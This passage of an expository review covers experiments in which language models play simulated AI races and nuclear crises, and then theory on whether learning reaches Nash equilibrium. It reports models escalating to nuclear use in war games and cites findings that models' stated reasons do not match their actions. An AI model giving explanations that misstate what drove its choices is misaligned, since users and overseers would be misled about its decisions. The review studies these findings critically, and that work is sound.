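3. A separate program, the engine, calculates progress and payoffs and determines at random whether the race continues.
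4. The software writes the new state into the next prompt.

If a reply doesn't follow the required format, the software substitutes a default move. Pham and colleagues then count the whole race as contaminated, because one wrong move affects every later round.

A language model retains nothing between requests, so its only memory is what the software puts into the next prompt. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives each player a record of its own past moves and reasons but never shows it the rival's reasons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows each player what its rival announced and did over the last five turns, and shows serious betrayals for longer.

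Researchers can describe a situation to a language model in words instead of assigning a payoff to every combination of strategies. They can therefore add wavering allies or an expiring mining permit without calculating how each affects the payoffs. Players can also send messages and write down their reasons. Their moves usually still come from a fixed list, with two options in the example race and 30 in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

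A model's stated reasons show which considerations it connects with a move, but they may not be what produced the move. Payne has each model assess the situation and forecast its rival's move, then feeds that text into the decision. Chupilkin's instructions list the action first and the reasoning last, so a model that fills in the fields in order writes its explanation after its move.

### Keeping track of the race

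To test whether a model understands the race, Pham and colleagues wrote 41 short questions about it and collected 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
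| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen could repeat the rules but mostly failed to apply them over several rounds. Accuracy was 52.1 percent on questions without a worked calculation and 75.6 percent on questions with one.

Rewording the game without changing its rules also changed how Qwen played. Pham and colleagues presented the race through eight stories and replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story moved the share of Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points. Six comparisons between a story and a plain abstract version showed a difference in play when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe.

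In a story about technology, Qwen never played Unsafe at any level of risk. The evolutionary model with strong selection predicts 99 percent Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. Qwen failed a comprehension test for these stories, updating the state correctly only 12.5 percent of the time, so its moves are unlikely to be a considered response to the incentives.

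Checking comprehension first is good practice, but Pham and colleagues did not put the 41 questions to the seven models whose races they later analysed. Qwen's errors are weak evidence of how those models would do, because some of them are far more capable. We still do not know whether each of the seven could keep track of the race.

### How seven models played

Each of the seven models raced against a copy of itself, with 60 simulated players per model. Pham and colleagues compared them with 340 people from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models. The human average was 56 percent.

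The models also reacted differently to risk. These are the shares of Unsafe play in whole races, with the human figures starting from the second round:

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
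| 90% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models raced less as the risk rose, but the drop was much smaller than theory predicts. GPT-5-nano mostly played Safe even at 10 percent risk, where Always Unsafe dominates Always Safe. The word "Unsafe" may have caused this, since developers train models to avoid unsafe behaviour.

Claude Opus 5 seems to have followed a simple rule. It played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk, and its average of 33 percent matches always playing Unsafe at one of the three risk levels and never at the other two. In the two-strategy payoff table, that rule leads to the equilibrium with the higher payoff at every level. The rule works well against a copy that also follows it. A rival that played Unsafe in a single round at 60 percent risk would beat it, but self-play doesn't test the model against such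 a rival.

Pham and colleagues' main finding is that people's play varies more than any one model's. A program that groups similar sequences of moves found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three of them and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets hundreds of different people against one model with one prompt. One person who played 60 races might be just as repetitive. Still, a simulated industry made of copies of one model will have too little variety. Mixing models would add some, but the different behaviours might not appear in the same proportions as they do among people.

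A model can match the human average without reacting to the same things people do. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next move for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but among the weakest for GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was closest to the human one. The rival's last move also predicted Claude Opus 5's next move, but this was because both copies of the model were responding to the same level of risk, not because they were imitating each other.

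### Larger races and assigned personalities

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. In Han and colleagues' evolutionary model, larger groups race more, but neither language model showed a steady increase. The test is weak because it has only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. Adding companies also changes the round payoffs and lengthens the prompt.

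Without an assigned personality, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it played Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues point out that a company that often plays Unsafe moves faster and is therefore more likely to be in the lead, so the higher rate among leaders need not mean that leading makes a company bolder.

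Changing the executive's description from the most cautious of six personalities to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points across the models tested. Among the human participants, measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with Unsafe play. An assigned personality works as an instruction, so researchers who assign personalities to make simulated boards more realistic are largely determining the result themselves.

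### Extra players, messages and a known ending

Chupilkin uses a simpler game to test ideas from international relations. In each period, every player chooses to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The prompt gives no numerical payoffs but ranks the outcomes in the same order as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Attacking a peaceful rival is best, followed by mutual peace and then mutual attack, and doing nothing while the rival attacks is worst.

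The basic version has two players who don't know how long the game will last. The others add a third player, a public message board, or the information that there are exactly ten periods. Every version in fact stops after ten. Four models played each version 20 times against copies of themselves, 320 games in all. Chupilkin's totals and differences imply these shares of games that ended in an attack:

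| Model | Basic game | Three players | Messages | Known ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 30% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| All models | 65% | 81% | 43% | 100% |

Knowing when the game would end had the clearest effect. Even Claude Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic game, always ended up at war under this condition. In 60 of the 80 games the attack came in the first period, and many players explained it by reasoning backwards from the last period.

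A third player makes war more likely partly because one more player can attack. GPT-5 Mini's games ended in war 75 percent of the time in the basic two-player game. If each player decided independently, each stayed peaceful half the time. Three such players would all stay peaceful in one game in eight, so 88 percent of games would end in war. The same calculation for all four models gives an average of 71 percent. About a third of the increase from 65 to 81 percent therefore requires no change in behaviour. Most of the rest comes from Claude Sonnet, which did become more aggressive.

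First-period wars fell from 51 in Chupilkin's basic game to 33 in the version with messages, even though no player had read a message before making its first move. Players could read a message only in the period after a rival sent it. After the first period, each version had only one war, so there was almost no later conflict for messages to prevent. These results don't fit well with Chupilkin's conclusion that messages reduce conflict by helping players signal their intentions and build trust. The prospect of talking, or just the mention of it in the prompt, seems to have mattered more than what the players wrote.

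### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a player gave a public signal and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 actions ran from complete surrender through conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack, each with a score that the players couldn't see.

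The engine compares the two actions and gives territory to the side that escalated further. A lead of five points ends the game. Nuclear-level actions have a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three more steps, and only the player who took the action learns that the extra escalation was unintended.

Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns, and twelve had one after 12 to 20 turns. Leaving out games in which a model played itself, the results were:

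| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most, with its median peak escalation score rising from 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which is above the score for threatening to destroy cities. In one game it was mostly restrained for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing its rival's record of empty threats. GPT-5.2 may have exploited that reputation or simply reacted to the approaching deadline.

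Payne suggests that training gives GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat can overcome. This is plausible and fits Chupilkin's result for known endings. But the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one deadline briefing, the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation", and in another, "all options must be considered" to save the regime. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

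Escalation was common. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, and opponents responded by de-escalating in only 14 or 18 percent of cases, depending on which of Payne's two counts one uses. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in the scenario in which players were told to strike first. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

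No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training or concern for reputation might explain it. A simpler explanation is that conceding loses territory, which decides the game, and that several briefings warn that backing down will lead to disaster. The win rates also reflect the game's design, which mostly rewards willingness to escalate. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game that had no deadline, but a government might well prefer its restraint to Claude's victories.

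This also limits what the tournament can contribute to the debate about deterring an AI race by threats of sabotage, because threats failed in a game that rewards players for ignoring them. Newer models have since replaced all three that played, and the win rates do not describe these replacements. Pham and colleagues were already testing Claude Sonnet 5 six months after Payne's study.

### Language models as users, developers and regulators

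*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* uses the regulation game that Alalawi and colleagues studied with the replicator equation. One copy of a model plays a user, another a developer and a third a regulator. The models were GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both now old.

When users could make their trust depend on the regulator's record, GPT-4o tended towards trust, safe development and enforcement in single-round games, while Mistral Large tended towards no trust, unsafe development and lax regulation. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria when enforcement is cheap. In the first, the developer and the regulator earn 3.5 each, and neither gains by changing strategy. In the second, complying and enforcing would cost money and bring in nothing, because users do not trust.

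When enforcement costs 5, a regulator that enforces loses 1 while a lax one breaks even, so the good equilibrium disappears. GPT-4o still leaned towards trust and compliance, apparently for reasons other than the payoffs. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* suggests that GPT-4o's training data reflect real attitudes to AI companies and regulators, but no experiment tests this.

The pattern changed again in ten-round games. The developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among those played by Mistral Large dipped and then recovered. A researcher who used only one of these models, or only one game length, could have drawn the opposite conclusion about whether conditional trust helps.

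### Earlier comparisons with experts

According to Payne, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait, choosing from 21 actions over two moves.

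GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The more capable models were less like the experts on this measure. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of a new AI weapon to select targets. When Lamparth and colleagues had a model write out a team's discussion, the simulated players agreed with one another far too readily.

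Lamparth and colleagues found that even describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, whereas personalities had very large effects in Pham and colleagues' later races. Newer models may follow such descriptions more closely. The tasks also differ, since Lamparth and colleagues had one model speak for a whole team, while each model in the races played a single company.

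Results from games with many turns also suggest that whether language models escalate depends on the model, the length of the game and what the rules reward. GPT-5.2 was restrained in some of Payne's scenarios and extremely aggressive in others, and Claude Sonnet never attacked in Chupilkin's basic game.

Newer models still don't reliably choose what people choose. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with students who had the same briefings and options in four crisis exercises. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched about 17 to 33 percent of the time. Agreement with one group of students is a harsh standard, though, because another group might also have chosen differently.

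Solopova and colleagues also found that the models' explanations did not match their actions. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, cooperation and reducing risk, yet all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

### Tests of strategy or artefacts of the prompt

Chupilkin presents such experiments as a cheap and transparent way to test strategic theories. The best evidence for this view is that rule changes had similar effects on models that otherwise behaved very differently. Adding a third player made war more likely for all four models. Allowing messages made war less likely for three of them and left the fourth's rate at zero. A known ending always led to war. This agreement would be surprising if the moves were only an accident of one developer's training.

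However, all four models were almost certainly trained on the same textbooks. Backward induction from a known last round is a standard lesson in game theory, and Gemini's output included a plan to use it before Gemini did so. A model that repeats a theorem provides little independent evidence that the theorem describes behaviour. Fudenberg and Levine report that people's first choices in laboratory games seldom resemble an equilibrium, so attacking in the first period probably makes the models less like people. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* avoids some of the problem of shared textbooks by using an unfamiliar game, in which its two models behaved differently.

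Wording is the other main concern. Chupilkin did not vary the prompt, arguing that no natural set of all possible prompts exists and that a small change in wording might create a different game. But a few paraphrases would show whether the rules matter more than the wording. A third player raised the frequency of war by 16 percentage points in Chupilkin's game, while changing the story altered Qwen's play by as much as 34 points. Qwen is a weaker model, so this doesn't refute Chupilkin's result, but a 16-point effect should be tested with paraphrased prompts. Phrasing alone is much less likely to explain the effect of a known ending on Claude Sonnet, which went from no wars to war in every game.

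These experiments are therefore better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. To test the result for known endings with people, for example, researchers could tell half the pairs in the example race that it will last exactly nine rounds and leave the other half uncertain about its length. Models can also help find faults in a game before anyone pays participants to play it. A model that deliberately stayed half a step behind at 90 percent risk would draw attention to the rule that losers can't suffer a setback.

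### Stand-ins and advisers

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the model is for. A model that stands in for a person, a board or a government has to behave as they would. It can match the human average without doing so. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, came within two points of that average but reacted to different things than people did. The model must also respond as people do when the rules change, which researchers can check only where they already have human data. Nobody has such data for board decisions at leading AI companies.

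Governments and companies may also ask language models for advice. The model's own behaviour then matters, including tendencies from training that would otherwise be artefacts to remove. If a model recommends restraint until a deadline approaches and then recommends a gamble, its users need to know, whether or not a human adviser would do the same. Sensitivity to wording becomes a practical danger, because two officials could describe the same crisis differently and receive opposite recommendations.

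Studying advisers requires different experiments. The models in Payne's tournament acted as leaders, and the engine carried out whatever they chose. People can question or reject a real adviser's recommendation, so a useful test would also measure how they respond to it. The teams in Lamparth and colleagues' exercise made recommendations to a president, but the second move was the same whatever they advised. Results also no longer apply once an organisation switches to a new model, so it would have to repeat the tests with each version and with the prompts its staff use.

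An obvious way to test language models on AI races is to ask one whether a company should shorten its safety testing because a rival is about to release a product. Pham and colleagues come closest to this test, but their models chose between labelled moves in a game with known payoffs. Company staff asking a model for advice would describe the situation in their own words and would probably not call either option "Unsafe".

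## Whether learning leads to equilibrium

Neither people nor language models reliably play an equilibrium the first time they face an AI race. Defenders of equilibrium usually reply that this hardly matters, because players will eventually learn to play one through experience. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes this reply as a common answer to evidence that equilibria are hard to calculate. It also notes that economists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of learning rules since about 1950, but no known rule is easy to follow and reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game.

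### A regulator and a company that never settle

Suppose a regulator chooses whether to inspect a company, and the company chooses Safe or Unsafe development. The regulator wins 1 point from the company if it inspects Unsafe development or does not inspect Safe development. Otherwise the company wins 1 point from the regulator. This is matching pennies with different labels, so the only equilibrium is for each player to choose each of its options with probability 1/2.

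Let them take turns, each playing the best response to the other's last choice, starting from an inspection and Safe development:

1. The regulator stops inspecting, because the company is Safe.
2. The company switches to Unsafe, because nobody is inspecting.
3. The regulator starts inspecting again.
4. The company returns to Safe, which puts both back where they started.

Adjusting gradually doesn't help. Let x be the probability of an inspection and y the probability of Unsafe development. With a separate replicator equation for each player, they change as follows:

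dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Inspections become more common when y is above one half, and Unsafe development becomes less common when x is above one half. These equations keep the product x(1 − x) × y(1 − y) constant. At the equilibrium the product is 0.0625. If x starts at 0.8 and y at 0.5 it is 0.04, so the players can never reach the equilibrium. They circle it instead:

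| Probability of inspection | Probability of Unsafe | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | The company becomes safer |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | The regulator relaxes |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | The company cuts corners |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | The regulator tightens up, and the cycle restarts |

Players who adjust in separate steps do worse. Under a rule called multiplicative weights, each player gives every action a weight, multiplies it by e^(η × payoff) after each round, and chooses actions in proportion to their weights. With η at 0.5 and the same starting point, the product falls from 0.040 to 0.037 after one step and 0.033 after two, and it keeps falling, so the swings get wider.

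Averaged over a full cycle of the replicator equations, the regulator inspects half the time and the company is Unsafe half the time, as in the equilibrium. Their behaviour is still very different from equilibrium play, because anyone who has watched one cycle can forecast the next, while players who randomise are unpredictable. The regulators and developers in Alalawi and colleagues' model cycle for much the same reason.

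### Players who know only their own payoffs

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium to find. In 2003 and 2006 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a more surprising result, that simple learners can also miss a pure equilibrium that exists. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, give the conditions. A learning rule is simple here if it meets three requirements:

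- It is uncoupled, meaning that a player knows its own payoffs but not its rivals'.
- The player remembers only the last round.
- The rule doesn't change over time.

With three or more players, no simple rule is certain to settle at a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. For exactly three players, the proof requires each to have at least three actions. The result holds even in games where a player is never indifferent between two of its actions.

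The proof depends on players not knowing each other's payoffs. Suppose only company J could gain by changing its action. Every other company knows that its own action is a best response, but without knowing J's payoffs, it can't rule out that this is an equilibrium. A rule that is certain to settle at equilibria must therefore make the others stay put, so only J moves. Hart and Mas-Colell constructed a game with a ring of such situations, in which each move by a single player leads to the next. Players who start in the ring go round it forever, although the game has an equilibrium elsewhere.

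The first requirement describes AI companies fairly well, since none of them knows exactly how much a rival values being first. The second doesn't, and relaxing it changes the result, because with two rounds of memory an uncoupled rule can reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. For example, each player could repeat its action if no player's action changed between the last two rounds and its own was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Play then keeps changing until the players choose the same equilibrium twice in a row, and it stays there.

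This blind search is slow. Five companies with two actions each have 32 possible combinations. If one of these is an equilibrium, the companies take about 1,000 rounds on average to hit it twice in a row.

### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that even when players know everything about the game, no deterministic, memoryless and continuous rule is guaranteed to lead them to equilibrium in every game. A rule is deterministic and memoryless if the players' current mixed strategies fully determine how those strategies change next. It is continuous if a small change in the starting point makes only a small difference after any fixed time.

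The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Each player has three strategies, so a pair of mixed strategies is a point in a four-dimensional space. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop with six straight sides. A learning rule that drew the whole space onto the loop would be like pulling a drumskin onto its rim, which can't be done without tearing it. Play must therefore stay away from the loop from some starting points.

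Milionis and colleagues present this in their abstract as a general limit on learning. Biggar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original theorem, point out two restrictions. One is that the game is degenerate, meaning that coincidences in its payoffs give some mixed strategy more best responses than it would have in a typical game. Almost any small change to the payoffs removes these coincidences.

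The other restriction is a demanding definition of convergence. The theorem requires a single measure of progress that falls whenever the players are away from equilibrium and has the same value at every point of the loop. Without this requirement, players in any game could converge by choosing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it from wherever they start. The theorem therefore shows that no continuous rule can converge to the loop as a whole under this definition, but it does not show that players in some games can never reach an equilibrium.

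A second theorem by Milionis and colleagues covers approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. It applies to a range of payoffs around the original game, so it does not need an exact coincidence, but it uses the same demanding kind of convergence. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, it holds for ε up to about 0.09. That would be about nine points in the example race at 10 percent maximum risk, where payoffs in the two-strategy table run from 5.4 to 109.4.

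### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

Players can head straight for an equilibrium only if they already know where one is. A puzzle about a huge building with numbered rooms illustrates why finding one is difficult. Each room has at most one entrance and one exit, and a short program takes any room's number and gives the rooms before and after it. Room 0 has an exit but no entrance. A visitor who starts there and keeps walking can't loop back, because no room has more than one entrance, so the walk must end at a dead end. The goal is to find a dead end or the start of another path.

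A solution certainly exists, but nobody knows a method that is always much faster than walking from room to room. If room numbers have 100 binary digits, there are about 10^30 rooms, and checking a billion of them a second could take longer than the age of the universe.

Computer scientists call this puzzle End of a Line, and PPAD is the class of problems that a computer can quickly translate into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is in this class, since a classic algorithm by Lemke and Howson finds one by following a path of this kind. A computer can also quickly turn any End of a Line puzzle into a two-player game whose equilibria reveal the solution, which makes the equilibrium problem PPAD-complete. A fast method for all two-player games would therefore solve every End of a Line puzzle quickly, and PPAD would equal P, the class of problems that computers can solve in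 a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

If players could quickly reach an equilibrium in every game by following an easily computed rule, a computer could find the equilibrium by simulating them. A learning rule that works quickly in every game is therefore about as unlikely to exist as a fast algorithm for computing equilibria.

These results concern the hardest games, though. The two-strategy race can be solved with a few lines of arithmetic. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extends the hardness result to very close approximations but also cautions that game problems need not be hard to solve in practice.

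### Slow learning with easy steps

Hardness of this kind still allows a rule that takes an enormous number of easy steps. Biggar and colleagues ask whether such a rule could exist for all games. They call a rule locally tractable if players can work out their next step in a reasonable time, however many steps they need in total.

The rule of moving straight towards one equilibrium fails this test. Calculating a single step would reveal the direction of the equilibrium, and so a line on which it must lie. Biggar and colleagues give a fast method for finding any equilibrium on a given line. Calculating one step is therefore as hard as finding an equilibrium, and if it were easy, P would equal PPAD.

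They also construct a more elaborate rule that divides the space of strategies into regions and leads towards a different equilibrium in each. Its steps head straight towards an equilibrium from almost every point if the game has only one equilibrium, but from almost no point if it has several. A version that was easy to compute could therefore be used to tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium. That problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as difficult as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

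Their most general theorem covers any learning rule with an easily calculated measure of its progress. If such a rule reached equilibrium in every game, the complexity classes PPAD and CLS would be equal, though most researchers think CLS is smaller.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no locally tractable rule converges in every game unless P equals PPAD. They also prove that a standard type of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it at a limited number of points, can't settle the conjecture. Modellers of AI races have no practical deterministic rule that is known to converge in every game, though nobody has proved that such a rule is impossible.

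### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some other hardness results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which turned out to be false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, and ETH held that any algorithm for it needs at least 2^(cn) time for formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that is faster than this for large enough n, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new exponent as roughly n log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n.

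The main results on equilibria fare as follows:

| Task | Assumption behind the hardness result | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find an exact or very precise equilibrium with two players | P ≠ PPAD | Unaffected |
| Decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Find a rough approximation with two players | ETH for PPAD | Stands |
| Find a rough approximation with the highest total payoff | ETH | Has lost its support |
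| Find a rough approximation with many players, counting only payoff look-ups | None | Unaffected |

The third row concerns two-player games with n strategies each, for which a known algorithm finds a rough approximation in about n^(log n) steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 10^30 steps for 1,000 strategies. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein (2016) proved that no algorithm can do much better if "ETH for PPAD" is true, a separate hypothesis that solving End of a Line takes nearly exponential time.

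The two hypotheses are related, because a computer can write an End of a Line puzzle as a 3-SAT formula of proportional length. The new algorithm therefore also speeds up End of a Line. But Rubinstein's version of the hypothesis allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the new algorithm saves less than one such factor. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) states the lower bound so that it fails only if End of a Line has an algorithm whose exponent is a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99. The new 3-SAT algorithm is far from giving one.

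The fourth row matters for AI races, where one equilibrium can be much better than another. Its lower bound assumed ETH itself. The bound may still be true even if ETH is false, and a weaker assumption about 3-SAT would probably restore most of it.

Rubinstein's result for many players, in the last row, needs no assumption. With n players, any method must look up a number of payoffs that grows exponentially with n.

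None of this makes equilibria easier to find today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

### Chaos

If players do not reach an equilibrium, their play may not repeat either. When two players have two actions each, two numbers describe the state of play. By a classical theorem, play under a smooth learning rule in two dimensions either settles down or ends up in something close to a cycle. With more actions or players, the theorem no longer applies and play can become chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in the starting point grows until the two paths are unrelated.

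In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed that learning can fail to reach equilibrium even in rock-paper-scissors. They simulated two players who gradually shifted towards the actions that had worked well. When one player's gain was exactly the other's loss, some starting points led to regular cycles and others to chaos.

In 2013, Tobias Galla and Farmer studied randomly generated two-player games with many actions. The outcome depended mainly on how long players remembered past payoffs and whether their interests conflicted. Players with short memories settled at a single point. Players with long memories settled at one of many possible points if their payoffs tended to rise and fall together, but often behaved chaotically if their interests were opposed.

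Companies in an AI race compete for the prize but also share an interest in avoiding a common danger, such as the one in Gan's model. Chaos is more likely when companies with long records of each other's behaviour compete for market share than when they all mainly fear the same accident. The simulations did not include AI races, so this is only a guide to where to look for chaos.

### What low regret guarantees

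Learning gives more reliable results when the aim is modest, such as low regret. Regret can also be measured over a record of play, as how much more per round a player would have earned by always using its best single action against the same moves by its rivals. A low-regret rule drives this average towards zero whatever the rivals do. Multiplicative weights is such a rule if the player chooses η well.

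If every player has low regret, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Such an equilibrium assigns a probability to each combination of actions so that no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. The players' choices may be linked, unlike in a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two companies repeatedly run the 60 percent version of the example race. In half of the races both play Safe, and in the other half both play Unsafe, so each averages (59 + 27.2)/2 = 43.1. If its rival's choices stayed the same, a company would average 32.2 by always playing Safe and 37.9 by always playing Unsafe. Neither company would do better by always playing one action, so this pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because two companies that each mixed Safe and Unsafe independently could not match every time.

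"Coarse" refers to the weakness of the definition. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a referee picks one of the six combinations without a tie, each with equal probability, and privately tells each player which move to make. Players who follow the referee average zero, and a player who always played rock instead would also average zero. But a player told to play rock knows that the opponent has been told to play paper or scissors, and would do better with scissors. The arrangement is still a coarse correlated equilibrium, because the definition only considers alternatives that a player commits to before hearing the referee.

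The guarantee covers only averages. Milionis and colleagues point out that it can hold while day-to-day play cycles or is chaotic. In the four-step cycle, for example, the regulator and the company each win twice and lose twice. Each would have done equally well by repeating any one action throughout, so neither has any regret over a full cycle.

Low regret is also not always desirable. At 30 percent maximum risk, the example race is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Unsafe scores 26.1 points more than Safe against a Safe rival and 42.2 more against an Unsafe one. Two companies that always play Safe therefore have an average regret of 26.1 each. Low-regret learners must rarely play Safe, and they earn 47.6 points per race instead of the 59 they would earn if both always played Safe. The regret calculation holds the rival's past moves fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the rival stayed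 Safe only because the company did.

### Games in which learning settles

Biggar and colleagues list three kinds of game in which some learning rules converge to equilibrium: two-player zero-sum games, two-player games in which one side has only two strategies, and potential games. Other rules may not converge in the same games. In matching pennies, for example, fictitious play converges on average, while the replicator equation cycles.

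In a potential game, a single number, the potential, rises whenever a player makes a change that benefits itself. Players who improve one at a time can't cycle, because they would have to return to a lower value. The two-strategy race is an example. At 60 percent risk, switching from Safe to Unsafe lowers a company's payoff by 10.4 if its rival is Safe and raises it by 21.8 if its rival is Unsafe. If mutual Safe play has a potential of 10.4, mutual Unsafe play 21.8 and unequal play 0, then whenever a company switches, its payoff changes by the same amount as the potential. Learning therefore settles, but mutual Unsafe play has the highest potential even though it is worse for both companies, and which outcome they reach depends on where they start.

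Potential games are very rare among all possible games, so Johnston and colleagues ask whether learning reaches equilibrium in a typical game. They give equal weight to every possible combination of the players' rankings of outcomes, excluding those with ties. For each game, they draw an arrow from each combination of actions to any combination that one player can reach by switching to a best response. In a simple learning rule called best response with inertia, each player switches to its best response with some fixed probability in each round and otherwise repeats its last action. If a path of arrows leads from every combination of actions to a pure equilibrium, players following this rule are certain to reach one eventually.

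The nine-round race at 90 percent risk shows why inertia helps. If two companies both start at seven Unsafe rounds and always respond at once, they will alternate between seven and eight forever, as self-play does. If each responds only half the time, every race has a 50 percent chance that exactly one company moves. One company is then at seven and the other at eight, which is an equilibrium.

When there are many players relative to the number of actions each can take, Johnston and colleagues prove that this rule succeeds in all but an exponentially small fraction of games that have a pure equilibrium. Their result is consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, because the ring of situations in that proof is possible but rare.

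AI races have few competitors and many possible strategies, which is the subject of a companion paper. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, find that the number of players then makes a large difference:

| Players, each with very many actions | Share of games with a pure equilibrium in which best-response paths connect every other outcome to every equilibrium |
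|---|---|
| 2 | Approaches 0 |
| 3 | About 98.7% |
| 4 | About 99.998% |

With two players, best responses usually fail to reach an equilibrium from some starting points. If players accept any improvement, not just the best one, they have more routes to choose from, and almost all two-player games that have an equilibrium then have a path to one from every starting point.

These findings seem to conflict with simulations by James Sanders and others, which Milionis and colleagues cite as evidence that chaos is typical. But the two lines of work study different learners. Sanders's players gradually adjust their mixed strategies, while Johnston and colleagues' players jump between pure actions with enough randomness to try every path eventually. This can take a very long time, and Johnston and colleagues expect best response with inertia to need exponentially many rounds.

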